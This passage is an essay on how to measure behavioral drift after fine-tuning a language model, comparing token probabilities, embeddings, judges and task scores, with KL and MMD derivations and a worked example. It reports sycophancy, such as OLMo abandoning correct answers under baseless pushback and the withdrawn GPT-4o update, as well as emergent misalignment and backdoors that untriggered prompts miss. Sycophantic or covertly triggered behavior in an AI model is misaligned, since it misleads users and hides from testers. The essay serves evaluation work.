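# Choosing the space in which to measure how much fine-tuning changed a language model's behavior

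## What is compared when two versions of a model are compared

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing language model to a purpose, such as following instructions, giving medical advice or writing in a particular style. It changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and this can alter behavior on any subject, including those the new training data didn't cover. Developers and outside testers therefore want to know how much a round of fine-tuning changed a model's behavior. They compare the behavior of the two versions rather than their weights, because nobody can tell from a list of weights what a user will notice. Behavior has no natural unit, so they must first represent it as probabilities, vectors, verdicts or test scores, and the measured change depends heavily on which they choose.

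### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the response ends. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities along the way:

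$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A three-token reply (counting the marker that ends it) whose tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 has probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.27. For each prompt, a model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses, and two versions of a model define two such distributions. These distributions are too large to write out in full. The Llama 3 models choose among 128,256 tokens and a long answer often runs to 250 of them, as Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) note in *Model Equality Testing*, so the number of possible answers of that length has almost 1,300 digits. Anyone who compares two models therefore works from a sample of prompts and a few responses to each.

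Training starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on reinforcement learning for language models, explains that such a model may well continue a quiz question with another quiz question, because that is what usually follows one in its training data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate good responses to instructions. Preference training uses pairs of responses in which people have marked the one they prefer, and makes the model more likely to produce the preferred kind. The best-known methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has the model attempt tasks whose results a program can check, such as math problems or code that must pass tests, and reinforces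 the attempts that succeed.

Developers often run all of these in sequence, and a customer may fine-tune the finished assistant again. The reference model is the version from immediately before the training under study.

### The parts of a drift measure

Most ways of measuring drift fit one pattern. Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ for the fine-tuned one:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, d\big(\varphi[\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)],\ \varphi[\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid x)]\big) \Big]$$

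Here $x$ runs over the prompt set, the inputs given to both versions. The representation map $\varphi$ turns each response into a point in some measurement space, and $\varphi[\pi]$ is the distribution of points that a model's responses produce. The distance $d$ measures how far apart two such distributions are. It might be KL divergence (the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities), total variation (the largest difference in the probability they give any event), or the difference between two scores. A very crude map might return 1 if a response passes an automatic check and 0 if it fails. Two models can then be at distance zero even though their responses differ, as Gao and colleagues point out.

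The choice of baseline already changes the number. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.5-9B on subtly harmful medical advice, and also trained a control on correct answers to the same questions. The untouched model refused 87.1% of harmful requests, the control 78.6% and the harmfully trained model 62.3%. Measured from the reference model the drop is 24.8 points, which is the effect of the whole fine-tuning. Measured from the control it is 16.3 points, which is closer to the effect of the harmful content alone. (With only 35 requests in the test, the gap between the untouched model and the control could be chance.)

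A comparison of two models can only detect differences that the prompts bring out. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) started from 8,100 prompts that people had written on value-related subjects. Many only asked for facts, such as the current rate of immigration. The final set was 550 questions that call for a judgment, such as whether to stop immigration. Two models could agree on all the factual questions and still disagree on these.

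The comparison also depends on the sampling settings: the temperature (how strongly sampling favors the most likely tokens), the length limit, and whether the model writes out reasoning before it answers. This last setting can matter more than everything else. Kaplan asked models questions that offered them more resources or access than their task needed, and counted how often they declined. With reasoning on, a model whose training data was three-quarters harmful declined 1.2 percentage points less often than the control, a difference within the margin of error. With reasoning off, the same model declined 30.4 points less often.

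A measured change should be compared with a noise floor, which is the difference the measure shows when nothing relevant has changed. Kaplan sampled each of 40 model configurations twice on those questions, and the two scores for the same configuration typically differed by about 3 points. Adding questions lowers the floor, but halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many. On small tests the floor is coarse because each answer makes up a larger share of the score. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of 72 questions with one response each and puts the base model's floor at about 1.4%, or one bad answer.

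Even a change that exceeds the floor may be too small to matter, and no statistical test can determine how large it must be. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) makes this threshold depend on the metric and the application, and uses 10 percentage points in its worked example.

### Four measurement spaces

Suppose a user writes that he is about to put his savings into his brother-in-law's restaurant and asks whether this is wise. In the space of token probabilities, we compare how likely each version of the model is to begin its reply with "Congratulations" rather than "Before", then do the same for each later token. Here the map $\varphi$ leaves the response unchanged, so every difference in wording counts.

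In the space of judgments, a person reads both replies and says which is more cautious, or gives each a score. A model judge, which is another language model with a written scoring guide, is often used instead of a person. In the space of task outcomes, each reply is scored by a fixed rule, such as whether it says that the money could be lost. If the user also asked for the monthly payment on a loan, the rule could be whether the figure is right.

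The remaining space consists of learned vectors, or embeddings. These can come from an encoder, a separate model trained to turn each reply into a list of numbers, so that two replies about the risks of restaurants are close together even if they share few words. They can also be the model's own activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing text. A reply's vector then depends on the model as well as on the reply, and only someone with access to the weights can compute it. Researchers usually look for a trait direction, a direction in activation space that separates examples of a trait, such as flattery, from examples without it. They then measure how far fine-tuning shifts the model's activations along that direction.

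Activations and outward behavior often change together. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) took directions for seven concepts, including refusal and power-seeking, and report correlations of up to 0.95 between movement inside the model and drift in behavior. But activations can also change while behavior stays the same. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026), which follows the geometric shape of a model's activations through training, reports substantial reorganization in three models whose refusal rates stayed within a noise floor of 2–3%. In Kaplan's reasoning model, the internal readings shifted steadily as the share of harmful data grew, but the answers it gave after reasoning didn't shift until that share reached 90%. An activation measure is therefore evidence about what a model might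 do under other settings, but weaker evidence about what its users see now.

### Value, form and skill

A value-relevant change is a change in what the model endorses, refuses, discloses or does to people. Changes in wording, length and layout are changes of form, and changes in what the model can get right are changes of skill. This definition is about conduct, whether or not a model has convictions. Defining values this way is common practice. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) defines AI values as behavioral traits that generated text can express, on the grounds that questionnaires for humans are built on the assumption of agency and coherent preferences. Bhatia and colleagues use stances, meaning the probability that a response supports, opposes or stays neutral on a topic. Stance alone would be too narrow here, since a model can stop warning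 people about risks while keeping all its opinions. A value-relevant change need not be for the worse, and a model becoming more careful also counts as one.

When a refusal becomes a polite redirection, it is not always obvious whether the change is one of form or of content. OpenAI used to train its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a replacement with three modes: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a courteous refusal that offers alternatives. The kind of change depends on what information reaches the user. If "I can't help with that" becomes an apology and a pointer to a licensed professional, the model still withholds the same information, and the change is mostly one of form. If it becomes a general overview of how car thieves work, which OpenAI's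 revised policy permits, the model now discloses something it used to withhold. The number of flat refusals would fall equally in both cases, so counting them would not distinguish the two. Yuan and colleagues avoid this problem by grading each response as safe or unsafe and then scoring helpfulness only among the safe ones.

More agreement with the user is harder to classify, because the user may be right. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, isolate agreement with a user who is wrong. They asked the open model OLMo-3-7B 1,000 factual questions, all of which it answered correctly, and then pushed back with messages such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model abandoned the right answer in 12% of cases after SFT and in 32% after preference training. The pushback carried no evidence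 and the model had just answered correctly, so the rise can't be explained by the model learning from the user or not knowing the subject. Endorsing false statements under pressure more often is a value-relevant change, whereas adding a warmer opening sentence to an unchanged answer is not.

If a model gives longer answers with the same advice, only the form has changed. Shortening answers can also remove content, as Han (2026) shows in *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*. Han trained a model to write shorter Korean prose with fewer lists, and the median response shrank from at least 1,329 characters to 152. The rate of unprompted warnings about investment risk, which the training never mentioned, fell by about 22 percentage points. Most of this drop came from the change in length. When Han fixed the length of responses for both versions, the gap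 narrowed to 3–5 points at 400 characters or more and vanished at 200 or fewer. Han therefore concludes that the training reduced how often the model gives these warnings, but does not claim that it damaged the model's ability to give them.

By the definition above, this is still a value-relevant change, because the investor no longer gets the warning, even though a change of form caused it. Shorter responses can still include the warning. Later training on disclosure raised the disclosure rate by roughly 60 to 80 points at every fixed length, with responses still shorter than the original model's. The exact sizes are uncertain because Han could not confirm afterwards which version of the model had produced the disclosure responses, and the two automatic detectors agreed far better on some versions than on others.

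When a fine-tuned model loses knowledge, it can seem to have become less cautious. If it stops warning that two medicines interact, it may have lost the fact, or it may still state the fact when asked directly but leave it out of its advice. The harmful reply is the same in both cases. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, built a benchmark with this confusion in mind. It covers emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task produces harmful behavior on unrelated prompts, and their definition requires a genuine change of behavior "rather than a loss of capability". They score coherence separately and drop responses that score too low, and they measure capability and refusals alongside misconduct. For twelve of thirteen training sets, they also train a control model on the same prompts with good answers. These measurements show whether competence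 fell at the same time, in which case the claim about values needs more support, but they don't prove why a particular answer went wrong.

### Why size and values are separate questions

The overall size of the change between two versions of a model includes differences of every kind, so it doesn't show whether the model's values changed. A change in values may be small, and a large overall change can come from form alone. *Creative Priming* (2026) compares training methods meant to make a model's writing more original, and notes that the embedding measure rises whether a method alters what the model says or only how it writes. One of the methods doubled the use of lists and shifted the frequencies of function words (words like "of" and "but", traditionally used to identify authors) more than any other method did, which suggests that much of its apparent originality was style.

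A small measured difference between two versions of a model can include an important change in behavior. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) reports that training a base model to be an assistant affects only a very small fraction of tokens, chiefly stylistic ones, including safety disclaimers. A disclaimer takes up a few tokens in a long reply, but it determines whether the reader is warned. Changes in skill can be just as concentrated. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found almost no change at more than 83% of token positions after one form of RLVR, and at more than 98% after another.

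Adding up value-relevant changes can also mislead, because changes in opposite directions cancel. In the study by Elcock and colleagues, SFT on mathematics and programming changed 60 alignment scores by an average of 5 points, ignoring sign. Of these scores, 28 rose and 30 fell, with extremes of +18 and −26, so the signed average would have been near zero.

OpenAI ran into this problem in practice in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. After release, the model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began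 withdrawing it within days. None of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations had tracked sycophancy.

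## Why the choice of space decides what counts as a change

None of OpenAI's evaluations scored flattery, so the change in GPT-4o that users noticed most could not show up in the results. More evaluations would have helped in that case, but nearly every measure of behavior would still ignore some changes by construction.

### How a map creates a blind spot

Every comparison of two models starts by describing their responses with a representation map $\varphi$, even if the description is simply the full text. The distance $d$ comes second and works only on the descriptions. Suppose fine-tuning changes a model's responses, but the descriptions of those responses occur exactly as often as before:

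$$\varphi[\pi_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid x)] = \varphi[\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)] \quad \text{for every prompt } x$$

Any distance between the two sides is then zero, because both have the same distribution. A larger sample or a better statistic can't recover the difference, because the map has already discarded it.

The choice of space therefore determines which changes a measure can't detect before anyone runs it. For example, suppose a checker records only whether a model calculated the monthly payment on a loan correctly. If fine-tuning makes the model stop warning that the interest rate can rise, the record stays the same, and the checker's author could have predicted this without seeing either model. Sometimes ignoring a change is useful, as when a tester wants to know whether the advice changed and uses a measure that ignores bullet points.

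A map that keeps the response intact loses no information, but it can only show changes on the prompts in the prompt set. No map can detect a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, if none of those prompts contains the trigger. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, acknowledge that their method is not designed to catch backdoors.

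### One distance, several maps

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance that makes the role of the map easy to see. It turns every response into a list of numbers $\varphi(y)$, averages the lists for each model, and takes the distance between the two averages:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\big\lVert \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[\varphi(y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}[\varphi(y)]\big\rVert$$

Here $P$ and $Q$ are the two models' distributions of responses to a prompt. Equivalently, MMD is the largest difference between a function's average value under $P$ and its average value under $Q$, across all functions in a certain class (Chau, Schrab and colleagues, 2025, *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty*). The word "maximum" in its name comes from this definition.

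The list $\varphi(y)$ may be far too long to write down. This causes no difficulty, because the calculation only needs a kernel, $k(y,y')=\varphi(y)\cdot\varphi(y')$, which scores how similar two responses are:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

Two models are far apart if each one's responses resemble each other more than they resemble the other model's.

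Gao and colleagues built Model Equality Testing on this formula, though they call the squared quantity MMD. Their test is for someone who pays to use a model over the internet, suspects that the provider has altered it, and can only collect samples. With the pass/fail map from the previous section, the average of the ones and zeros is the pass rate, so MMD is the gap in accuracy.

Exact match is the other extreme. The list now has one entry for every possible response, with a 1 for the response the model gave and 0 everywhere else. This MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so in principle it can detect any change. But it needs an enormous number of samples, because two long responses are almost never identical, and if every response in the sample is unique, there are no matches to count.

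Gao and colleagues got the best results from a string kernel in between, which counts the positions at which two responses have the same token. (The related Hamming distance counts the positions at which two strings differ.) Averaging over a model's responses then gives the frequency of every token at every position, but not which tokens occur together. Suppose one model answers "sell stocks" half the time and "buy bonds" the other half, while a second answers "buy stocks" half the time and "sell bonds" the other half. If each word is one token, both models have the same token frequencies at each position, so the Hamming MMD between them is zero even though they give opposite advice.

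Real alterations rarely cancel out so exactly. In Gao and colleagues' main experiment, models continued 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages, writing up to 50 tokens each time. Some models had their weights stored at lower precision, and others had a watermark, a statistical signature hidden in the choice of words. With ten samples per passage on average and a false alarm rate set at 5%, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning that it detected a typical alteration about three times in four.

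The Hamming test was much weaker when the only change was storing the weights as 16-bit rather than 32-bit numbers. Other tests reached full power on this change once they had enough samples, but the Hamming test improved slowly. Gao and colleagues infer that the two versions differ in ways the Hamming kernel hardly captures.

They also tested light fine-tuning by training Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of code, with a small learning rate, and again asking it to continue Wikipedia passages. After one pass through the data (42 updates to the weights), the test detected the change more than half the time. So a comparison on text unrelated to the training can show that fine-tuning took place, but not what it did.

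Two of these maps can place the same models at quite different distances from each other. On a set of programming problems, Gao and colleagues compared the Hamming MMD between pairs of models with the gap in their accuracy, and found a moderate correlation ($R^2 = 0.392$). In one of the pairs where the two measures disagreed most, two versions of Llama 3.1 8B had similarly poor accuracy, but one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense with long runs of exclamation marks. The pass/fail map puts these two models close together, while the string kernel puts them far apart.

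The map can also be an encoder, so that $\varphi(y)$ is the embedding of a response. Comparing only the average embeddings amounts to using a linear kernel, which *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) gives as an example of a kernel that cannot tell all distributions apart. For instance, a model that always takes a neutral position on immigration could have the same average embedding as one that argues strongly for it half the time and strongly against it the other half. A Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\lVert u-v\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$ for embeddings $u$ and $v$, avoids this problem because it is characteristic, meaning that its MMD is zero only when the two distributions of embeddings are equal. However, no kernel can separate two opposite answers if the encoder gives them the same vector.

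### Two guarantees about KL divergence

KL divergence can work directly on the probabilities of whole responses, before any map has simplified them. For one prompt, the KL divergence of the fine-tuned model from the reference model is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}}\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y \pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. KL is zero only if the two models give every response the same probability.

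The data-processing inequality makes the loss of information precise. In the form that van Erven and Harremoës (2012) prove in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, it holds that processing the outcomes of two distributions in the same way can never increase the KL divergence between them:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\varphi[\pi_{\text{new}}]\,\Vert\,\varphi[\pi_{\text{ref}}]\big)\le \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}}\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

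The inequality also holds when the processing involves chance, so even an erratic human or model judge cannot raise KL, as long as the judge doesn't know which model wrote which response. The inequality compares KL before processing with KL after it, so it doesn't imply that a distance between embeddings, which has different units, must be smaller than a KL divergence.

Van Erven and Harremoës also show that if we sort the outcomes into finitely many groups and compute the KL of the group frequencies, the full KL is the supremum over all possible sortings, meaning the highest value these results reach or approach. A large KL thus means that some way of sorting the responses gives a large KL between the two models' group frequencies. The sorting could be by the advice the responses give or by whether they begin with a heading.

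A small KL does more for a tester, thanks to Pinsker's inequality. Let $A$ be any set of responses, such as all those that help with a crime. Then

$$\big|\pi_{\text{new}}(A\mid x)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)\big|\le\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{new}}\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

The largest value the left side can take is the total variation between the two models. If KL is 0.02 nats, no yes/no behavior has become more or less frequent by more than 10 percentage points, including behaviors that nobody thought of testing. From 2 nats upward the limit is 100 points or more and says nothing. (A different bound, by Bretagnolle and Huber, stays below 100 points for any finite KL, though at 4 nats it is already about 99.)

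For rare harms, the guarantee requires a very small KL. To be sure from KL alone that the rate of any harmful behavior has risen by no more than a tenth of a percentage point, a tester would need a KL of at most 0.000002 nats for the whole response. Real fine-tuning is unlikely to stay under that limit because, as *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) points out, small differences per token add up over a response. When KL is averaged over a prompt set, the bound limits only the average change in the rate, so behavior on a few prompts can change completely while the average stays low.

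### Why KL cannot replace the other measures

KL is hard to beat as a general test for change. It detects any change in the model's output distribution on the prompts tested, no map can raise it, and a low value limits the change in every behavior on those prompts. But KL alone is of little use to someone who wants to know whether the model's values changed, because such a sensitive measure tends to register a change after every fine-tuning.

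Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, describe a test that can detect a single step of fine-tuning. They send each version of a model the single letter "x" ten times, ask for one token in reply each time, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They then average the values for each token and compare the averages between versions.

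On 290 altered models, Chauvin and colleagues' method gave an altered model a higher reading than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a test using multiple-choice algebra questions and 67.0% for Model Equality Testing. Many of the alterations were tiny, which put Model Equality Testing at a disadvantage. At the prices Chauvin and colleagues used, hourly checks for a year cost $0.14 with their method and $146 with Model Equality Testing. The algebra test did better than Model Equality Testing even though its map keeps far less of each response, so how well a test detects change depends on how noisy its readings are as well as how much its map preserves.

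The blind-spot argument still holds despite these results, because detecting a change is much easier than finding out what happened. Fine-tuning usually alters all of a model's weights, so it leaves traces almost everywhere, and one token after the letter "x" can reveal almost any change. Chauvin and colleagues say that they don't try to distinguish between causes. Their users want to reproduce an experiment or keep an application stable, so both a new graphics card in the data center and a new attitude to medical risk concern them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) likewise aims to detect changes "regardless of the change's origin or intensity". Such a method can't rank two fine-tuned models by how much their values changed.

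Richter and colleagues instead measure only a behavior that the tester has chosen. The tester picks a program that scores the behavior from 0 to 1 and sets a tolerance, and the test detects a change only if the distribution of scores has moved by more than that tolerance. In one experiment the behavior was toxicity, and they set the tolerance at the distance produced by changing the sampling settings alone. All five versions of Llama 3 8B that they had trained on unrelated tasks exceeded it. The version whose toxicity changed most had been trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences. It moved further than a model deliberately trained to refuse less, which would have been hard to predict from the training data. Because the scores measure only toxicity, the test would miss a change in any other behavior.

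### Four responses to one question

An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. The man who wants to put his savings into his brother-in-law's restaurant asks a model for advice. The model can explain honestly in plain prose that he might lose the money, give the same advice as a bulleted list, recommend the investment in nearly the same words as the first response, or, very rarely, offer to help him falsify a loan application. Three models are fine-tuned from the same reference model, and each becomes more likely to give a different one of the last three responses.

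| Response | Reference | Fine-tune 1 (format) | Fine-tune 2 (stance) | Fine-tune 3 (rare harm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain honest advice | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| Same advice as a list | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Opposite advice | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.499 | 0.009 |
| Criminal help | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.021 |

Only two terms of the KL for fine-tune 1 differ from zero, because the last two probabilities haven't changed:

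$$0.09\ln\frac{0.09}{0.98}+0.90\ln\frac{0.90}{0.01}=-0.2149+4.0498=3.8349$$

For the embeddings, assume an encoder places the list 0.10 away from the plain advice, the opposite advice 0.05 away and the criminal help 0.50 away. Real encoders often put opposite stances close together when the wording is similar. Each fine-tune moves probability from the plain advice to one other response, so the average embedding moves by the probability moved times the distance between the two responses. For fine-tune 1, that is 0.89 × 0.10 = 0.089.

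One judge accepts honest advice in either format and records how often the model gives it. Another judge also considers how bad the other responses are, scoring severity as 0 for honest advice, 1 for the opposite advice and 50 for criminal help.

| Measure | Fine-tune 1 (format) | Fine-tune 2 (stance) | Fine-tune 3 (rare harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL from the reference model (nats) | 3.83 | 1.66 | 0.044 |
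| Shift of the average embedding | 0.089 | 0.025 | 0.010 |
| Fall in the rate of acceptable advice | 0 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Rise in average severity | 0 | 0.49 | 1.0 |

The model that learned to write lists changed the most as measured by KL and by embeddings, but its rate of acceptable advice didn't change at all. The model that recommends the restaurant half the time changed the most by that rate. The severity scores rank the models in the reverse of the KL order. All four rows are correct calculations from the same probabilities.

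The Pinsker bound holds in every case but is too loose to help much. For fine-tune 3, it limits the change in any behavior to 14.9 percentage points, but the largest actual change is 2 points. For fine-tune 1, the bound exceeds 100 points.

A formula used by Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, shows where each KL comes from. Sort the responses into failures and successes, and write $p_{\text{new}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ for the two models' failure rates. Then

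$$\mathrm{KL}=\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{new}}\,\Vert\,p_{\text{ref}})+p_{\text{new}}\,K_{\text{fail}}+(1-p_{\text{new}})\,K_{\text{success}}$$

The first term is the KL between the two failure rates. $K_{\text{fail}}$ is the KL between the two models when only their failures are considered, and $K_{\text{success}}$ is the same for successes. If any response other than honest advice counts as a failure, all 3.83 nats of fine-tune 1 come from the last term, because the fine-tune replaced one acceptable response with another. For fine-tune 2, 1.61 of the 1.66 nats come from the first term.

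Reichherzer and colleagues want to estimate how often one specified failure occurs, and call the last two terms a nuisance. In their setting, the nuisance is small enough to tolerate. They exaggerated the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base model step by step, so that a rare coding failure became common. Across six fine-tunes of one base model, with the same prompt and the same failure, the failure rate plotted against KL followed roughly the same curve over about four orders of magnitude. KL can thus be a fair guide to a behavior if little else changes. But which term counts as a nuisance depends on the question. In fine-tune 3, about 70% of the small KL comes from the term for failures, because the failures shifted from mostly bad advice to mostly help with crime. A tester who only counts failures would miss this shift, which is the worst part of the change.

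A small enough KL limits the rise in average severity when the weights stop at 50, but it may not when they have no ceiling. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the outcomes of the reference model are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high average while its KL is arbitrarily close to zero. They construct it by raising the probability of outcomes above some very high level $t$ to about $c/t$. This raises the average by about $c$ or more however large $t$ is, while the KL shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. If the outcomes are light-tailed, the change in the average must go to zero as the KL does.

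Kwa and colleagues studied the reward scores used in RLHF and found that samples from two reward models looked mostly light-tailed. Harm to people may still be heavy-tailed, since one ruined life can outweigh a great many mediocre answers. A small KL therefore doesn't establish a limit on expected damage without some evidence about how bad the worst cases can get.

### How other inputs would change the order

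The probabilities, embedding distances, severity weights and decision to accept lists in this example are all invented, and different choices would change the rankings.

KL depends on how rare the new behavior was before fine-tuning. If the reference model had already used lists 40% of the time and plain prose 59%, the KL for fine-tune 1, with the same final probabilities, would be only 0.56 nats. The change of stance would then rank first, even though bulleted lists would be just as important as before. The direction of KL also matters in general, but reversing it here gives 2.29, 0.64 and 0.017 nats for the three values, which leaves their order unchanged.

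With embeddings, fine-tune 2 would rank above fine-tune 1 if the encoder placed the opposite advice more than about 0.18 away from the honest advice instead of 0.05. Many encoders scale their vectors to length 1, and with these fine-tune 3 could not rank first while the list stays 0.10 away. Two such vectors are at most 2 apart, so shifting 2% of the probability moves the average by at most 0.04.

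The judgments are no more robust. A company that runs a voice assistant might reject every bulleted list because lists sound terrible when read aloud, and fine-tune 1 would then show the largest fall in acceptable advice, at 0.89. On severity, fine-tune 3 is worse than fine-tune 2 only if criminal help is weighted more than 24.5 times as heavily as bad investment advice. Most people would probably set the weight higher than that, but this is a moral judgment that can't be derived from the data.

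The example also assumes that the tester knows the exact probabilities. Someone who draws ten responses from fine-tune 3 has an 81% chance of seeing no criminal help. Rarer failures are even harder to detect. Reichherzer and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write code that doesn't leak secrets through its running time, and 2,000 samples from each version typically contained no failures. They needed a few hundred thousand samples in total to show that the fine-tuning had made failures rarer.

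## Change measured in token probabilities

Counting rare failures takes many samples because each response yields only a yes or a no. Token probabilities provide far more information. Anyone who can run both versions of a model can compute the probability each assigns to a given text, even a harmful answer that neither would write in a million attempts. This requires no encoder or judge, and the tester doesn't have to decide in advance which behavior to look for. The tester still has to reduce two very long lists of probabilities to one number, and the usual methods don't always agree.

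### The two directions of KL

The KL defined earlier averages over the fine-tuned model's responses and is called reverse KL. Forward KL averages over the reference model's responses instead:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\Vert\pi_{\text{new}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Reverse KL is large when the fine-tuned model often does something that used to be rare, while forward KL is large when it has nearly stopped doing something that used to be common. Suppose a reference model helps with a certain fraud in 1% of its responses and the fine-tuned model does so in 50%. Reverse KL is then 1.61 nats and forward KL is 0.64. If instead the reference model warns about a drug interaction in 50% of its responses and the fine-tuned model does so in 1%, reverse KL is 0.64 nats and forward KL is 1.61. Both rates change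 by 49 percentage points, but reverse KL is two and a half times as large for the added fraud help as for the lost warnings.

The gap can be much wider. If the reference model argued for and against a policy equally often, and the fine-tuned model only argues for it, in the same words the reference model used, reverse KL is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while forward KL is infinite. *SafeSteer* (2026) calls reverse KL mode-seeking and trains with it for this reason, to push a model toward a single explicit refusal. When reverse KL is used to measure drift, the same property means it can stay modest even if a model loses much of its variety.

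Researchers use both directions of KL. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* reports reverse KL. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, use forward KL to measure every fine-tuned version from the same fixed point. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) averages the two. Published figures are therefore hard to compare unless readers know the direction.

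Total variation has no direction:

$$\mathrm{TV}=\tfrac12\sum_y\big|\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big|$$

Total variation runs from 0 to 1 and equals 0.49 for both the fraud and the warning. It also does not account for how rare a response was before fine-tuning. A response whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred adds about 0.01 to total variation, whether it is a joke or a bomb recipe. The same response adds 0.09 nats to reverse KL, because its probability has grown ten thousandfold.

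### Estimating both from samples

Nobody can sum over all possible responses. To estimate reverse KL, a tester samples $N$ responses from the fine-tuned model, runs each one through both models, and adds up the log probabilities that each model gives to its tokens. The average difference is the estimate:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big[\ln\pi_{\text{new}}(y_i\mid x)-\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)\big]$$

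For forward KL, the responses come from the reference model and the difference changes sign.

This estimate is right on average but noisy. In the restaurant example, fine-tune 3 has a reverse KL of 0.044 nats. A sampled response with the usual honest advice contributes ln(0.96/0.98) = −0.02, and one with criminal help contributes ln(0.021/0.001) = 3.04. A batch of ten samples usually contains no criminal help, and the estimate is then slightly below zero, even though the true KL can't be negative.

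*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces the noise with a classical technique, Rao-Blackwellization. At every step a model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, but the plain estimate uses only the probability of the sampled token. The improved estimate computes the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled response and adds up the results. It has the same expected value as the plain estimate and can't be negative. If the criminal reply begins with a different word from the honest one, even a single sample of honest advice is enough for the estimate to reflect the increased probability of the criminal reply's first word. But if the replies diverge only after a rare opening, the sample must still contain that opening for the estimate to reflect the change.

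Total variation between next-token distributions is just as easy to compute exactly, and it is more informative than total variation between distributions over whole responses. A tester can estimate the whole-response version by averaging $\max(0,\,1-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi_{\text{new}}(y))$ over samples from the fine-tuned model. But a response whose log-ratio is 5 already contributes 0.993, so on long responses the average is often close to 1 for both mild and drastic fine-tunes.

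These measures all require log probabilities from both models, and the exact per-token versions require the full next-token distribution at each step. A tester with the weights can compute these, but a customer of a hosted model often can't get them.

### From tokens to whole responses

The chain rule for KL connects the two levels. The KL of a whole response is the sum of the next-token KLs along the way, averaged over the openings that the first-named model writes:

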